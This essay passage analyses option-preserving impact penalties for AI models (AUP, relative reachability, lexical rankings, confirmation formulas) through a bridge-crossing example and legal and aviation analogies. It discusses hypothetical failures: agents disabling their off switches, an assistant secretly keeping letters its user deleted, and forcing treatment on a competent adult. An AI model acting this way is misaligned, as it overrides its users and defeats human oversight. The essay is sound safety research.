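Dated options close constantly as time passes. Once the clock is part of the state, nobody can return to an earlier state, so a strict return rule forbids everything, including standing still. Turner and colleagues note a version of this problem in which a starting-state baseline can penalize the moving hands of a clock. Every override would also break the strict limit rule, because holding the walker for even one minute closes the option of being in Town a minute sooner.

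A designer could compare how many dated options each action closes instead of forbidding every loss. Suppose the assistant looks ten hours ahead and counts being at Home, Town, Junction or Far Bank in each hour as a separate option. Treatment counts once because it is available only in the first hour. If we ignore travel time, there are 41 options. Crossing closes 30 of them, a loss of 0.73 of the total, and waiting closes one, a loss of 0.02.

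The assistant needs dates to spot a deadline, but dates don't measure how much the deadline matters, and using them gives urgent goals almost no weight. An option available for an hour counts a tenth as much as one available for ten hours, and urgent goals are short-lived by definition. The further ahead the assistant looks, the stronger this bias becomes.

### Weighting options by importance

The natural repair is to give important options more weight. Let treatment have weight *w*, and let the other four places share the rest equally, so that each has (1 − w)/4. Crossing then loses 3(1 − w)/4 and waiting loses *w*. Crossing is the smaller loss when

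w > 3(1 − w)/4, or w > 3/7

That is about 0.43, compared with 0.2 when all five options count equally. At the threshold, each of the other places has a weight of 1/7, so treatment has to matter more than three times as much as being able to get Home.

Weights fit easily into the existing measures. Krakovna and colleagues write relative reachability and attainable utility as special cases of one formula, which multiplies the change in each state or goal by its own weight. Relative reachability sets all the weights equal, which is also an assumption about what matters, and not a very plausible assumption.

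But the assistant now has to know *w*. It may be obvious if the walker needs a blood transfusion, or if she wants a plaster for a blister. In cases between these, it depends on how she would compare the treatment with never going home, which the assistant can't learn from a map. Option counting was attractive because it seemed to make this knowledge unnecessary. Lindner and colleagues similarly argue that penalties for side effects still need a notion of which effects are good or bad, and that anyone who supplies one may get it wrong, just as designers get ordinary rewards wrong. They regard how to specify it as an open question.

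The assistant can infer some of the weights from the walker's behaviour. Suppose, as before, that each of the five options is equally likely to be her goal, and that walkers make the wrong move one time in twenty. Once she steps onto the bridge, there is a 46% chance that she wants Clinic and only a 7% chance that she wants Home, Town or Junction. With those probabilities as weights, crossing loses 0.07 and waiting loses 0.46, so the assistant should let her cross.

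This is a good answer, but the assistant reached it by working out what she probably wants. The same reasoning would lead it to let her cross without counting options. The answer also can't be used for the unconscious walker, who does nothing the assistant could learn from. Her weights would have to come from something she said earlier, or from a general view about what people in her position want.

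### A penalty instead of a ban

Another reply is to replace the veto with a penalty, which a large enough gain can outweigh, as in the omelette example from Krakovna and colleagues. At the bridge, if treatment is worth *R* and the designer multiplies losses by β, crossing scores *R* − 0.6β and waiting scores −0.2β. The assistant should therefore favour crossing when *R* is greater than 0.4β.

This lets the last visit count for a great deal if someone assigns it a large enough *R*. Using a penalty therefore requires the same knowledge as using weights, plus an exchange rate between options and everything else.

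Weighting the penalty too heavily against the reward can stop an agent from ever finishing its task. Turner and colleagues used small worlds to test attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes changes in how well an agent could achieve other goals. In most of these worlds, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. The agent could then achieve nothing else, so every auxiliary value fell to zero and the scaled penalty was 1. Finishing therefore earned a net reward of 1 − λ, where λ is the weight on the penalty. At the default λ of 0.67, the agent still gained 0.33 by finishing. When λ was above 1, it never finished.

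This happens partly because these worlds end when the agent reaches the goal. Still, the most desperate urgent goals require an act that achieves one thing and rules out everything else. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how wrong the stated reward might be, so a designer with serious doubts will choose a high λ. Doubt about goals was the original reason for preserving options, but here enough doubt stops the agent from achieving any goal.

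A deadline also raises the AUP penalty for crossing. Without one, the five auxiliary goals at Junction gave a scaled penalty of 2.99/4.51, or 0.66. Suppose that waiting one more step would make treatment impossible. The value of the Clinic goal after waiting then drops from 0.81 to 0, so the difference that crossing makes to that goal rises from 0.09 to 0.90, and the total by which AUP divides the penalty falls from 4.51 to 3.70. The scaled penalty becomes 3.80/3.70, or 1.03.

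So the penalty rises by more than half just when crossing becomes urgent. If crossing earns a task reward of 1, a λ of 0.98 is enough to prevent it under the deadline, whereas without the deadline λ would have to exceed 1.5. Counting only losses reduces the penalty to 0.76 but removes the feature that kept agents from disabling their off switches.

### Ranking caution above the task

Nayebi, by contrast, rules out the trade altogether. Nayebi ranks low impact fourth of five objectives and the task last, and enforces this ranking with very unequal weights. If the task reward always lies between −B and B, it can change by at most 2B. If *c* is the smallest impact the measure can register, the weight on low impact must be more than 2B/c times the weight on the task. With B = 10 and c = 0.1, that is more than 200 times. Even the smallest measurable impact then outweighs the largest possible gain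 in task reward, so no value of *R* will make the walker cross.

This design makes sense because if enough task reward could outweigh any impact, an agent that overestimated the importance of its task could justify almost anything. An assistant that wrongly believed the walker was dying would carry her over the bridge if its impact were only penalized, but not under Nayebi's ranking.

The ranking does leave room for people to decide for themselves. The assistant's first objective is to wait for a person's approval, and Nayebi says the fourth is meant to prevent irreversible actions "that the human does not explicitly approve". A conscious walker who asks for help might therefore get it. But Nayebi's model allows only two replies to the assistant, on and off, so it doesn't cover someone who says nothing because she has fainted.

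Nayebi also proves that the person's average benefit is at least zero. One assumption is that switching the assistant off at once has an average value of at least zero. This is reasonable for a chatbot, but not for an assistant attending to someone who will die if it does nothing. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the emergencies in which people would most want the assistant to act.

### An exception for emergencies

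If the ordinary rule fails in emergencies, the designer could suspend it when someone's life is in danger. The General Medical Council's guidance on unconscious patients is similar in that doctors decide whether to act based on medical need. This exception would let the assistant carry the unconscious walker to Clinic and would correct the count when she has a 40% chance of dying.

Someone still has to recognise the emergency, and may get it wrong. Autoland broadcast that the King Air's pilots were incapacitated when both were awake. If the assistant decides when the exception applies, one mistake about the walker's condition can remove the limit on what it may do to her. Doctors have training, colleagues and professional regulators to catch such mistakes, and an assistant would need something comparable.

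An exception for danger to life also does not cover the last visit to the father. Widening it to cover anything urgent would be dangerous, because urgency is easy to fake. Suppose a caller pretending to be from the walker's bank tells her that thieves will empty her account within the hour unless she moves her savings. The transfer is irreversible and she is sure it can't wait. The trigger rule would let the assistant delay the transfer, and she would probably be grateful afterwards. An exception that applied whenever she felt rushed would prevent that delay and mainly help the fraudster.

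The exception therefore works best when it names particular harms, such as death or the loss of a limb. It is then a list of failures, like the one a safety filter needs. The list can be a good one, but the designer has to decide which harms matter most.

### Letting the person push through

European Union law instead lets a car resist its driver, provided that the driver can overcome the resistance. *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires intelligent speed assistance, which works out the speed limit from road signs or map data and alerts a driver who exceeds it. The system must not affect the driver's ability to exceed the speed it prompts. Drivers must also be able to override automatic emergency braking and emergency lane-keeping.

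The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the detailed rules. A manufacturer can choose a system that only warns the driver or one that limits the car's speed, mainly by cutting engine power. A system that limits speed must act within 1.5 seconds. The driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder or deeper, and manufacturers may not require the driver to floor the pedal. The system then does not limit the speed again until, for example, the car slows to the limit or the limit drops. Drivers can also switch speed assistance off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car. In a memorandum on the rules, the Commission describes the driver as "always in full control" of the car's speed.

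The driver's override handles all three kinds of urgency without any weights. The car doesn't need to know whether she is taking someone to hospital, trying to reach a deathbed or bringing medicine to a brother, because she knows and can press harder. The override also protects her from the car's mistakes. A system passes the official road test if it identifies the correct limit for 90% of the distance driven, and for 80% on each type of road, so a driver may need to override it even when she isn't in a hurry.

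The drawback is that someone merely late for dinner can press just as hard. With this addition, the trigger rule no longer lets the assistant stop a determined person, only slow her down and make her think. That would be enough for a walker who didn't know about the bridge, but perhaps not for the woman on the phone to the fraudster, who is very determined.

People can also switch the system off. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, estimates in *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* (2021) that systems that cut engine power could reduce road deaths by 20%, though this is not a measured result. It expects much less from the most basic version, which sounds a warning for at most five seconds, because drivers find such warnings annoying and are more likely to turn them off. This suggests that how an assistant resists a person may matter as much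 as whether the person can overcome the resistance.

The Commission may want cars to limit speed more forcefully. The Leader's *EU to take control of your speed by 2030* (2026) reports that the Commission is examining technology that could automatically slow vehicles that exceed the limit. Petrík's *Pípanie bola len predohra* (2026) reports that it is considering a new generation of speed assistant that could reduce engine power. The present rules already allow manufacturers to fit such systems, so the important question for a driver with an urgent goal is whether she will still be able to override them by pressing the accelerator.

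### Hard and soft limits in the air

Aircraft makers have disagreed about this for decades. A *flight envelope* is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. Airbus (2023) reports that it has built envelope protection into all its aircraft programmes since the A320, introduced in 1988. *Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 1999) contrasts Airbus's hard limits with the soft limits of the Boeing 777. An Airbus pilot cannot pull more than 2.5 g, although the structure should withstand about 3.8 g. On the 777, the controls get heavier and warnings come on as the pilot nears the limit, but she can keep pulling. The aviation magazine *Airways* describes the same difference between later Boeing models and Airbus aircraft in their normal mode.

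Pilots who prefer soft limits point to a China Airlines Boeing 747 that went out of control over the Pacific in 1985 and fell about six miles in two minutes. The crew pulled more than 5 g to recover, which tore off large parts of the tail, and then landed safely in San Francisco. Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked on aircraft development for the Air Line Pilots Association, argued that pilots who can't use the aircraft's full performance don't have all their options in an emergency. He conceded that pulling too hard might damage the aircraft, but said that hitting the ground would damage it more.

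In this version of the objection, the urgent goal is survival. Overloading the aircraft may permanently close some options, but a crash closes all of them. A fixed load limit rules out overloading even when the alternative is a crash.

John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, answered that the design aims to keep aircraft out of such situations. He said the system on an Airbus would have given up altitude to maintain airspeed before the aircraft went out of control. Hard limits can also help a pilot who has run out of time. If she sees the ground ahead and pulls the stick all the way back, the aircraft moves to the best angle for climbing, retracts the speed brakes and applies take-off thrust. According to Evans, pilots lose less height this way than by flying the manoeuvre themselves. They can pull as hard as they like because the computer prevents them from stalling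 or breaking the aircraft.

Rogers wanted a button on the stick that would allow an extra half g with each of two presses, up to 3.5 g. Lauber replied that the extra load could turn a near-stall into a stall, and that no data existed for training pilots to use such a button. So even a carefully limited override has a drawback, because people have to learn when to use it and will seldom get practice.

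Lauber accepted that Airbus's designers probably hadn't foreseen every circumstance. The disagreement is therefore about which is more common, an emergency that the designers missed or a pilot who makes a foreseen emergency worse. Evans gives no accident rates for the two designs, and the 1985 dive is a single case, so the article can't settle this for aircraft. For a general assistant, soft limits seem better. Airbus's engineers know how a wing stalls, and nearly every pilot in a dive wants to get out of it. An assistant knows far less about why someone wants to cross a bridge, so it is much more likely to meet a case that its designers missed.

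Soft limits do have to give way quickly. If the walker needs three minutes to reach Clinic and has five, the assistant can spend up to two minutes asking whether she is sure. If confirmation takes three minutes, she will miss her deadline, just as she would if the gate were locked.

None of this helps the walker lying unconscious at Junction, because she can't push through anything. The limit rule keeps her from reaching Clinic, and the assistant can set it aside only under an exception for danger to life or on instructions she gave while she was well.

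## Choices that are meant to close options

A walker who leaves instructions for a day when she can't speak is deciding now what may happen to her later. People often limit their own futures this way when they make promises, marry, sell their homes, refuse treatment or give things away. These acts are valuable partly because they are hard to undo; a gift, for example, would be more like a loan if the giver could take it back at any time.

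Better weights can help an option count handle urgent goals, but they don't help when the person wants to lose the option. Suppose a woman deletes every letter from her former husband, and her assistant quietly keeps a copy in case she changes her mind. Deleting the letters would close the option of rereading them, so the trigger rule lets the assistant step in. Keeping a copy closes no options, so the limit rule also allows it, even though she wanted the letters gone.

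### What people gain by tying their own hands

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) studied tactics that depend on a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer says he will pay only $16,000, but the seller doesn't believe him, because he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Buying it at $19,000 would now cost him $24,000, more than it is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet, she has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

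The bet works only if the buyer can't get out of it. Schelling points out that the seller might find the third party and pay a modest sum to have the buyer released. An assistant that could cancel the buyer's commitments would be just as useful to her. If she knows it has that power, she can hold out for $19,000, and he is worse off even if the assistant never intervenes.

In this example the buyer gains only what the seller loses, and if the two bind themselves to different prices, there is no sale. Promises are a better case because both sides can gain. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges, and it helps the corporation borrow, since few people would lend money to a company that nobody could sue. Schelling also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but he remains captive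 because neither of them can find a way to make the promise binding, which would leave him free to inform later.

A defender of the criterion can reply that a promise often opens more options than it closes, as when a loan lets someone buy a house. The criterion could allow such promises if it compares the options opened with the options closed, but not if it forbids closing any option, and neither version helps the woman with the letters.

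Gerald Dworkin's *Is more choice better than less?* (1988, first published in 1982) makes a more general case, challenging the common assumption that an extra option can't hurt you because you don't have to take it. Schmidt's *Do we have too much choice?* (2025) reports Dworkin's observation that choosing takes time and effort, and that having a choice makes people responsible for what they choose. If an assistant secretly props up the bridge after the walker has moved to Far Bank, and her family finds out, they can ask her every week why she hasn't come home, whereas before she didn't have to explain why she lived there. Green's *Dworkin on choice* (2012) summarises Dworkin's further point that a liberty usually goes to everyone, so a person may object to it even if she never uses it.

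These examples show only that more choice is sometimes worse. Schmidt argues that they don't show people in rich countries have too much choice overall, and cites a review of 50 experiments on "choice overload" in which the average effect was close to zero. But even a few clear exceptions are a problem for an option-preserving assistant, because if it treats every lost option as a loss, it will in those cases work against people who know what they want.

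### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

The best-known argument for refusing to let someone close their own options is in *On Liberty*, where Mill agrees with the law's refusal to enforce a contract by which a man sells himself as a slave. Mill argues that we normally leave people's voluntary choices alone because choosing something is evidence that the chooser finds it desirable, or at least endurable. The slave gives that evidence only once, on the day of the sale. Afterwards he cannot leave, so his staying is not evidence that slavery suits him.

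Mill's example supports less than the condition on paternalism that Dworkin drew from it in *Paternalism*. The man in the example gives up all future use of his liberty. Mill says that ordinary life constantly requires people to accept smaller limits, and that they should generally keep their engagements. The remedy is also mild, since the law only has to treat the contract as void. An assistant could follow Mill by declining to help enforce such a contract, which is much less intrusive than physically stopping someone from signing it.

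Marriage is a harder case. Mill discusses Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that contracts for personal relations or services should bind people only for a limited time, and that either spouse should be able to end a marriage simply by saying so. Mill thinks people should have some freedom to back out of perhaps every engagement that isn't about money. But he finds Humboldt's argument too simple, because a marriage can create obligations to a spouse who has built a life around the promise, and to any children. A count of one person's options would leave out these obligations, which Mill thinks should make little difference to the legal freedom to leave but make a great difference to whether leaving is right.

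### Why a child's case is different

The philosopher Joel Feinberg came closer to the trigger rule when he argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future. He discussed *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court exempted Amish children from a school attendance law. According to *Pubertal Suppression for Transgender Youth*, Feinberg thought the Amish were severely limiting the lives and careers open to their children.

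Feinberg calls the rights at stake *rights-in-trust*. A child can't exercise them yet, but someone can violate them in advance. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) gives Feinberg's example of cutting off a child's legs, which violates her right to walk as an adult. The trustee protects these rights from other people and partly from the child herself. Irreversible decisions should therefore wait until she is old enough to make them.

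*Puberty Suppression for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria* quotes Feinberg as saying that a child's options should stay open only until the child has become a "self-determining adult capable of deciding among them". Deciding among options usually means giving some of them up, so an assistant that keeps guarding a competent adult's options withholds the choice they were kept open for.

*The ethics of Wegovy* describes one reason for the difference. On many accounts of autonomy, people need a stable sense of who they are and what they are committed to in order to govern themselves, and many children don't have this yet. An adult can lose it in delirium or mania, and her case is more like a child's until she recovers.

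The argument is disputed even for children. In *No right to an open future*, Millum finds no compelling case for a separate right of this kind, and holds that any justified claims made in its name rest on the child's interests or on other uncontroversial rights. Waiting can also close options. A child who puts off learning the violin until she is 18 has probably lost her chance to become a soloist.

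### A competent and settled choice

Suppose a competent adult refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons, knowing that she will die without it. Her death would close all her options, while a forced transfusion would leave nearly all of them open, so both rules permit an assistant to hold her down for it. Many legal systems let a competent adult refuse treatment even when the refusal will kill her, so the criterion would allow the assistant to force a treatment on her that her doctors legally could not.

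If a defender counts "never having had a transfusion" as one of the patient's options, the override would close that option permanently. But every override would then close some option, as with dated options, so the limit rule would forbid them all.

Schmidt gives a better argument for caution. People's values change, and they typically underestimate how much, so they have good reason to avoid irreversible commitments their future selves may not want. An assistant could fairly mention this to someone about to sell her home. But the argument applies to almost every lasting commitment, and the person can take it into account herself, so it doesn't show that any particular choice is a mistake.

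Schmidt also argues that some restrictions increase freedom over a whole life. Tobacco kills up to half of smokers and shortens lives by around 10 to 15 years, so curbing the freedom to smoke can leave people with more options in total. That may be a reasonable argument for tobacco control, but an assistant that applied it to one person's daily choices could take away her cigarettes and then her motorcycle, even if she had carefully considered the risks.

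### Mistakes and impulses

The criterion works much better when the person hasn't really chosen the result. She may press the wrong button, or wrongly believe that the option will still be open tomorrow. Or she may know what she is doing but be too angry to care, as when someone resigns during an argument.

These errors need different remedies. Asking "Delete all 4,000 photos?" catches a slip of the finger, but it doesn't help someone who wrongly believes she has a backup, because she will say yes again. She needs to be told that no backup exists. The angry employee already has all the facts, and she will probably give the same answer if asked again ten seconds later. The assistant would have to hold her letter until she has calmed down.

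When a choice closes options, a mistake would be serious, but the assistant needs other evidence to judge whether the user is making one. That evidence could be an order that doesn't fit what she said a minute ago, or a resignation letter that she wrote at two in the morning.

### Binding a later self

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. In psychiatry, a *Ulysses contract* is a similar arrangement. A person with bipolar disorder might write, while she is well, that doctors should treat her during a manic episode even if she refuses.

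The option rules conflict over a contract in which a woman agrees in advance to be treated when manic, even if she refuses at the time. Signing it closes her later option to refuse treatment, so the trigger rule lets an assistant stop her from signing. If she later becomes manic and starts giving away her savings, the same rule lets the assistant stop that too. But a strict limit rule forbids taking her to hospital against her will, because she would lose the option of spending that week at home.

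Adding up options over her whole life would probably favour the contract, since a week in hospital closes fewer options than losing her savings and her job. Counting options can give worse answers in other cases. Suppose a writer asks her assistant to block social media until five o'clock, then at three asks it to lift the block. Lifting it gives her more options, so an assistant that maximised options would always agree, and she could never use it to hold herself to her plan. But suppose a man of 20 joins a strict religious community and tells his assistant never to let him leave, and at 40 he wants to go. Here, counting options rightly favours letting him leave.

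The assistant needs to know whether the person can now understand and weigh the decision, and how much freedom they tried to give up earlier. The man of 40 fully understands the decision and has changed his mind, and his instruction had no end date, so it resembles Mill's slavery contract. The writer also understands her decision, but she gave up only an afternoon, and she gave the instruction so that the assistant would refuse even a clear-headed request at three o'clock. The manic patient may temporarily be unable to weigh the decision at all, which is the strongest reason to follow what she wrote when she could.

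Ulysses contracts also face serious objections. Someone has to judge that the episode has begun, and if they are wrong, they may lock up a healthy woman who has changed her mind. She may also have signed under pressure from her family or her doctors. A careful contract would therefore name the warning signs and the treatments she accepts, set a time limit, and let her revoke it whenever she is well. It would also require someone independent to confirm that she is ill. An assistant that enforced such a contract on its own would have none of these checks.

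Dementia is even harder because the person won't recover and say whether she is glad that people followed her instructions, as a patient can after a manic episode. *Autonomy and the Demented Self* asks whether people with advanced dementia should be free to give away their money or refuse treatment, and how far this depends on how important the decision is and how incompetent they are. Counting options leaves out the distress of being opposed, which the paper notes may do more harm than giving way.

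### Asking again, then obeying

If an assistant can't tell a settled choice from a mistake, it can ask. Heitzig and Potham worked out how often their power-maximizing robot would ask before carrying out an order it can't reverse. In their example, a person wants the robot to do either A or B. Each time she answers, she names the wrong one with probability ε. The robot commits in advance to act once she has given an order and confirmed it k − 1 times. If her answers disagree, they start again.

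The robot chooses the *k* that gives her the most power. Here that means the highest capability, which is her chance of getting what she wants, discounted for delay:

C(k) = γᵏp / (1 − γᵏq)

In this formula, p = (1 − ε)ᵏ is the chance that all *k* answers in a round are right, and q = 1 − p − εᵏ is the chance that they disagree. Each answer takes one step, and γ is the discount per step. With an error rate of 10% and γ = 0.99, the formula gives these results:

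| What the robot requires | Her capability | Chance of the wrong act | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 0.891 | 10% | 1 |
| One order and one confirmation | 0.964 | 1.2% | 2.4 |
| One order and two confirmations | 0.958 | 0.1% | 4.1 |

The robot therefore asks once more and then obeys. A second confirmation would make the wrong act rarer, but the delay would outweigh that benefit. The trigger rule would let the robot put her off forever, but here it can't, because if it never acted, she would get neither A nor B and her capability would be zero.

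The robot doesn't always ask more questions when she makes more mistakes. With the same discount, it acts at once if she errs 1% of the time and asks for two confirmations if she errs 30% of the time. At 49% it acts at once again, because her answers are barely better than coin tosses and she would often fail to confirm a correct order. It also stops asking if delay reduces the reward enough. With an error rate of 10% and γ = 0.9, it obeys the first order.

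The formula assumes that her errors are independent, which is reasonable for slips of the hand but not for false beliefs. If she has misread the label on A, she will probably misread it again. When her second answer always repeats her first, asking catches no errors, and the delay lowers her capability from 0.891 to 0.882.

The example also leaves out one of the robot's reasons to delay. Heitzig and Potham point out that carrying out an irreversible order ends the person's power to change her mind, so waiting keeps that choice open longer. But the robot in the example is perfectly impatient, meaning it considers only her power at the moment she starts to give her order. A robot that also cared about her later power might ask more often, even if she never made mistakes. Someone who has firmly decided to close an option has good reason to dislike that motive. The robot fixes the number of questions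 beforehand, which helps because she then knows when the asking will stop.

### Cooling-off periods

Impulsive choices call for a longer wait, which the law sometimes provides. European Union law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases without giving a reason. Exceptions include food that would spoil and urgent repairs for which the customer requested a visit.

With a right to withdraw, a purchase stands if the buyer does nothing for 14 days, whereas with a request for confirmation, it does not go through unless she confirms. The right to withdraw is easier on someone who has made up her mind, but it works only when the act can be undone. A cooling-off period after the crossing can't help the walker, so any delay has to come before it.

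Whether a waiting period comes before or after the choice also matters for commitments. Schelling's buyer could wait a week before making his bet and lose nothing, if the house is still for sale. But if he could cancel the bet during the week after making it, the seller would know that he wasn't yet bound and could hold out until the week ended.

A cooling-off period is hard to judge by how many people use it. If few buyers cancel, perhaps few regret their purchases, or perhaps most don't know they can cancel or forget the deadline. A high cancellation rate could mean that people are getting out of bad purchases, or that they order more carelessly because they can send things back. It would be better to ask buyers months later whether they wish they had cancelled. An assistant could at least remind its user the day before the deadline.

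Formalities can serve some of the same purposes without a long delay. Mill notes that the law often requires signatures and witnesses as evidence that both parties really made the contract and that nothing made it invalid. He suggests that sellers of poison might record the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose, which he thought would hardly inconvenience honest buyers. An assistant could similarly ask the walker to say in her own words what will happen to the bridge. Her answer would show whether she understands, which pressing "yes" twice would not.

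### A rule about mistakes

The trigger rule survives this objection if it governs when the assistant should check that a person means her choice. The more options the choice would close, the more effort the assistant should put into checking, by asking, explaining or, if there is time, waiting a little. Once a competent person who understands the consequences has confirmed her choice, the loss of options is no longer a reason to stop her.

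The limit rule needs less change, because it applies only to overrides. If the woman asks her assistant to destroy the letters, destroying them overrides nobody, even though it is permanent. The rule does need an exception for Ulysses contracts, in which a person authorises the assistant to resist her later. That exception should cover only what she agreed to while competent, and it should expire.

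With these changes, the person's consent determines what the assistant may do, and the number of options at stake determines how carefully it must check that she has consented. The assistant would ask the woman with the letters one question before they were destroyed, and it would not keep a copy.
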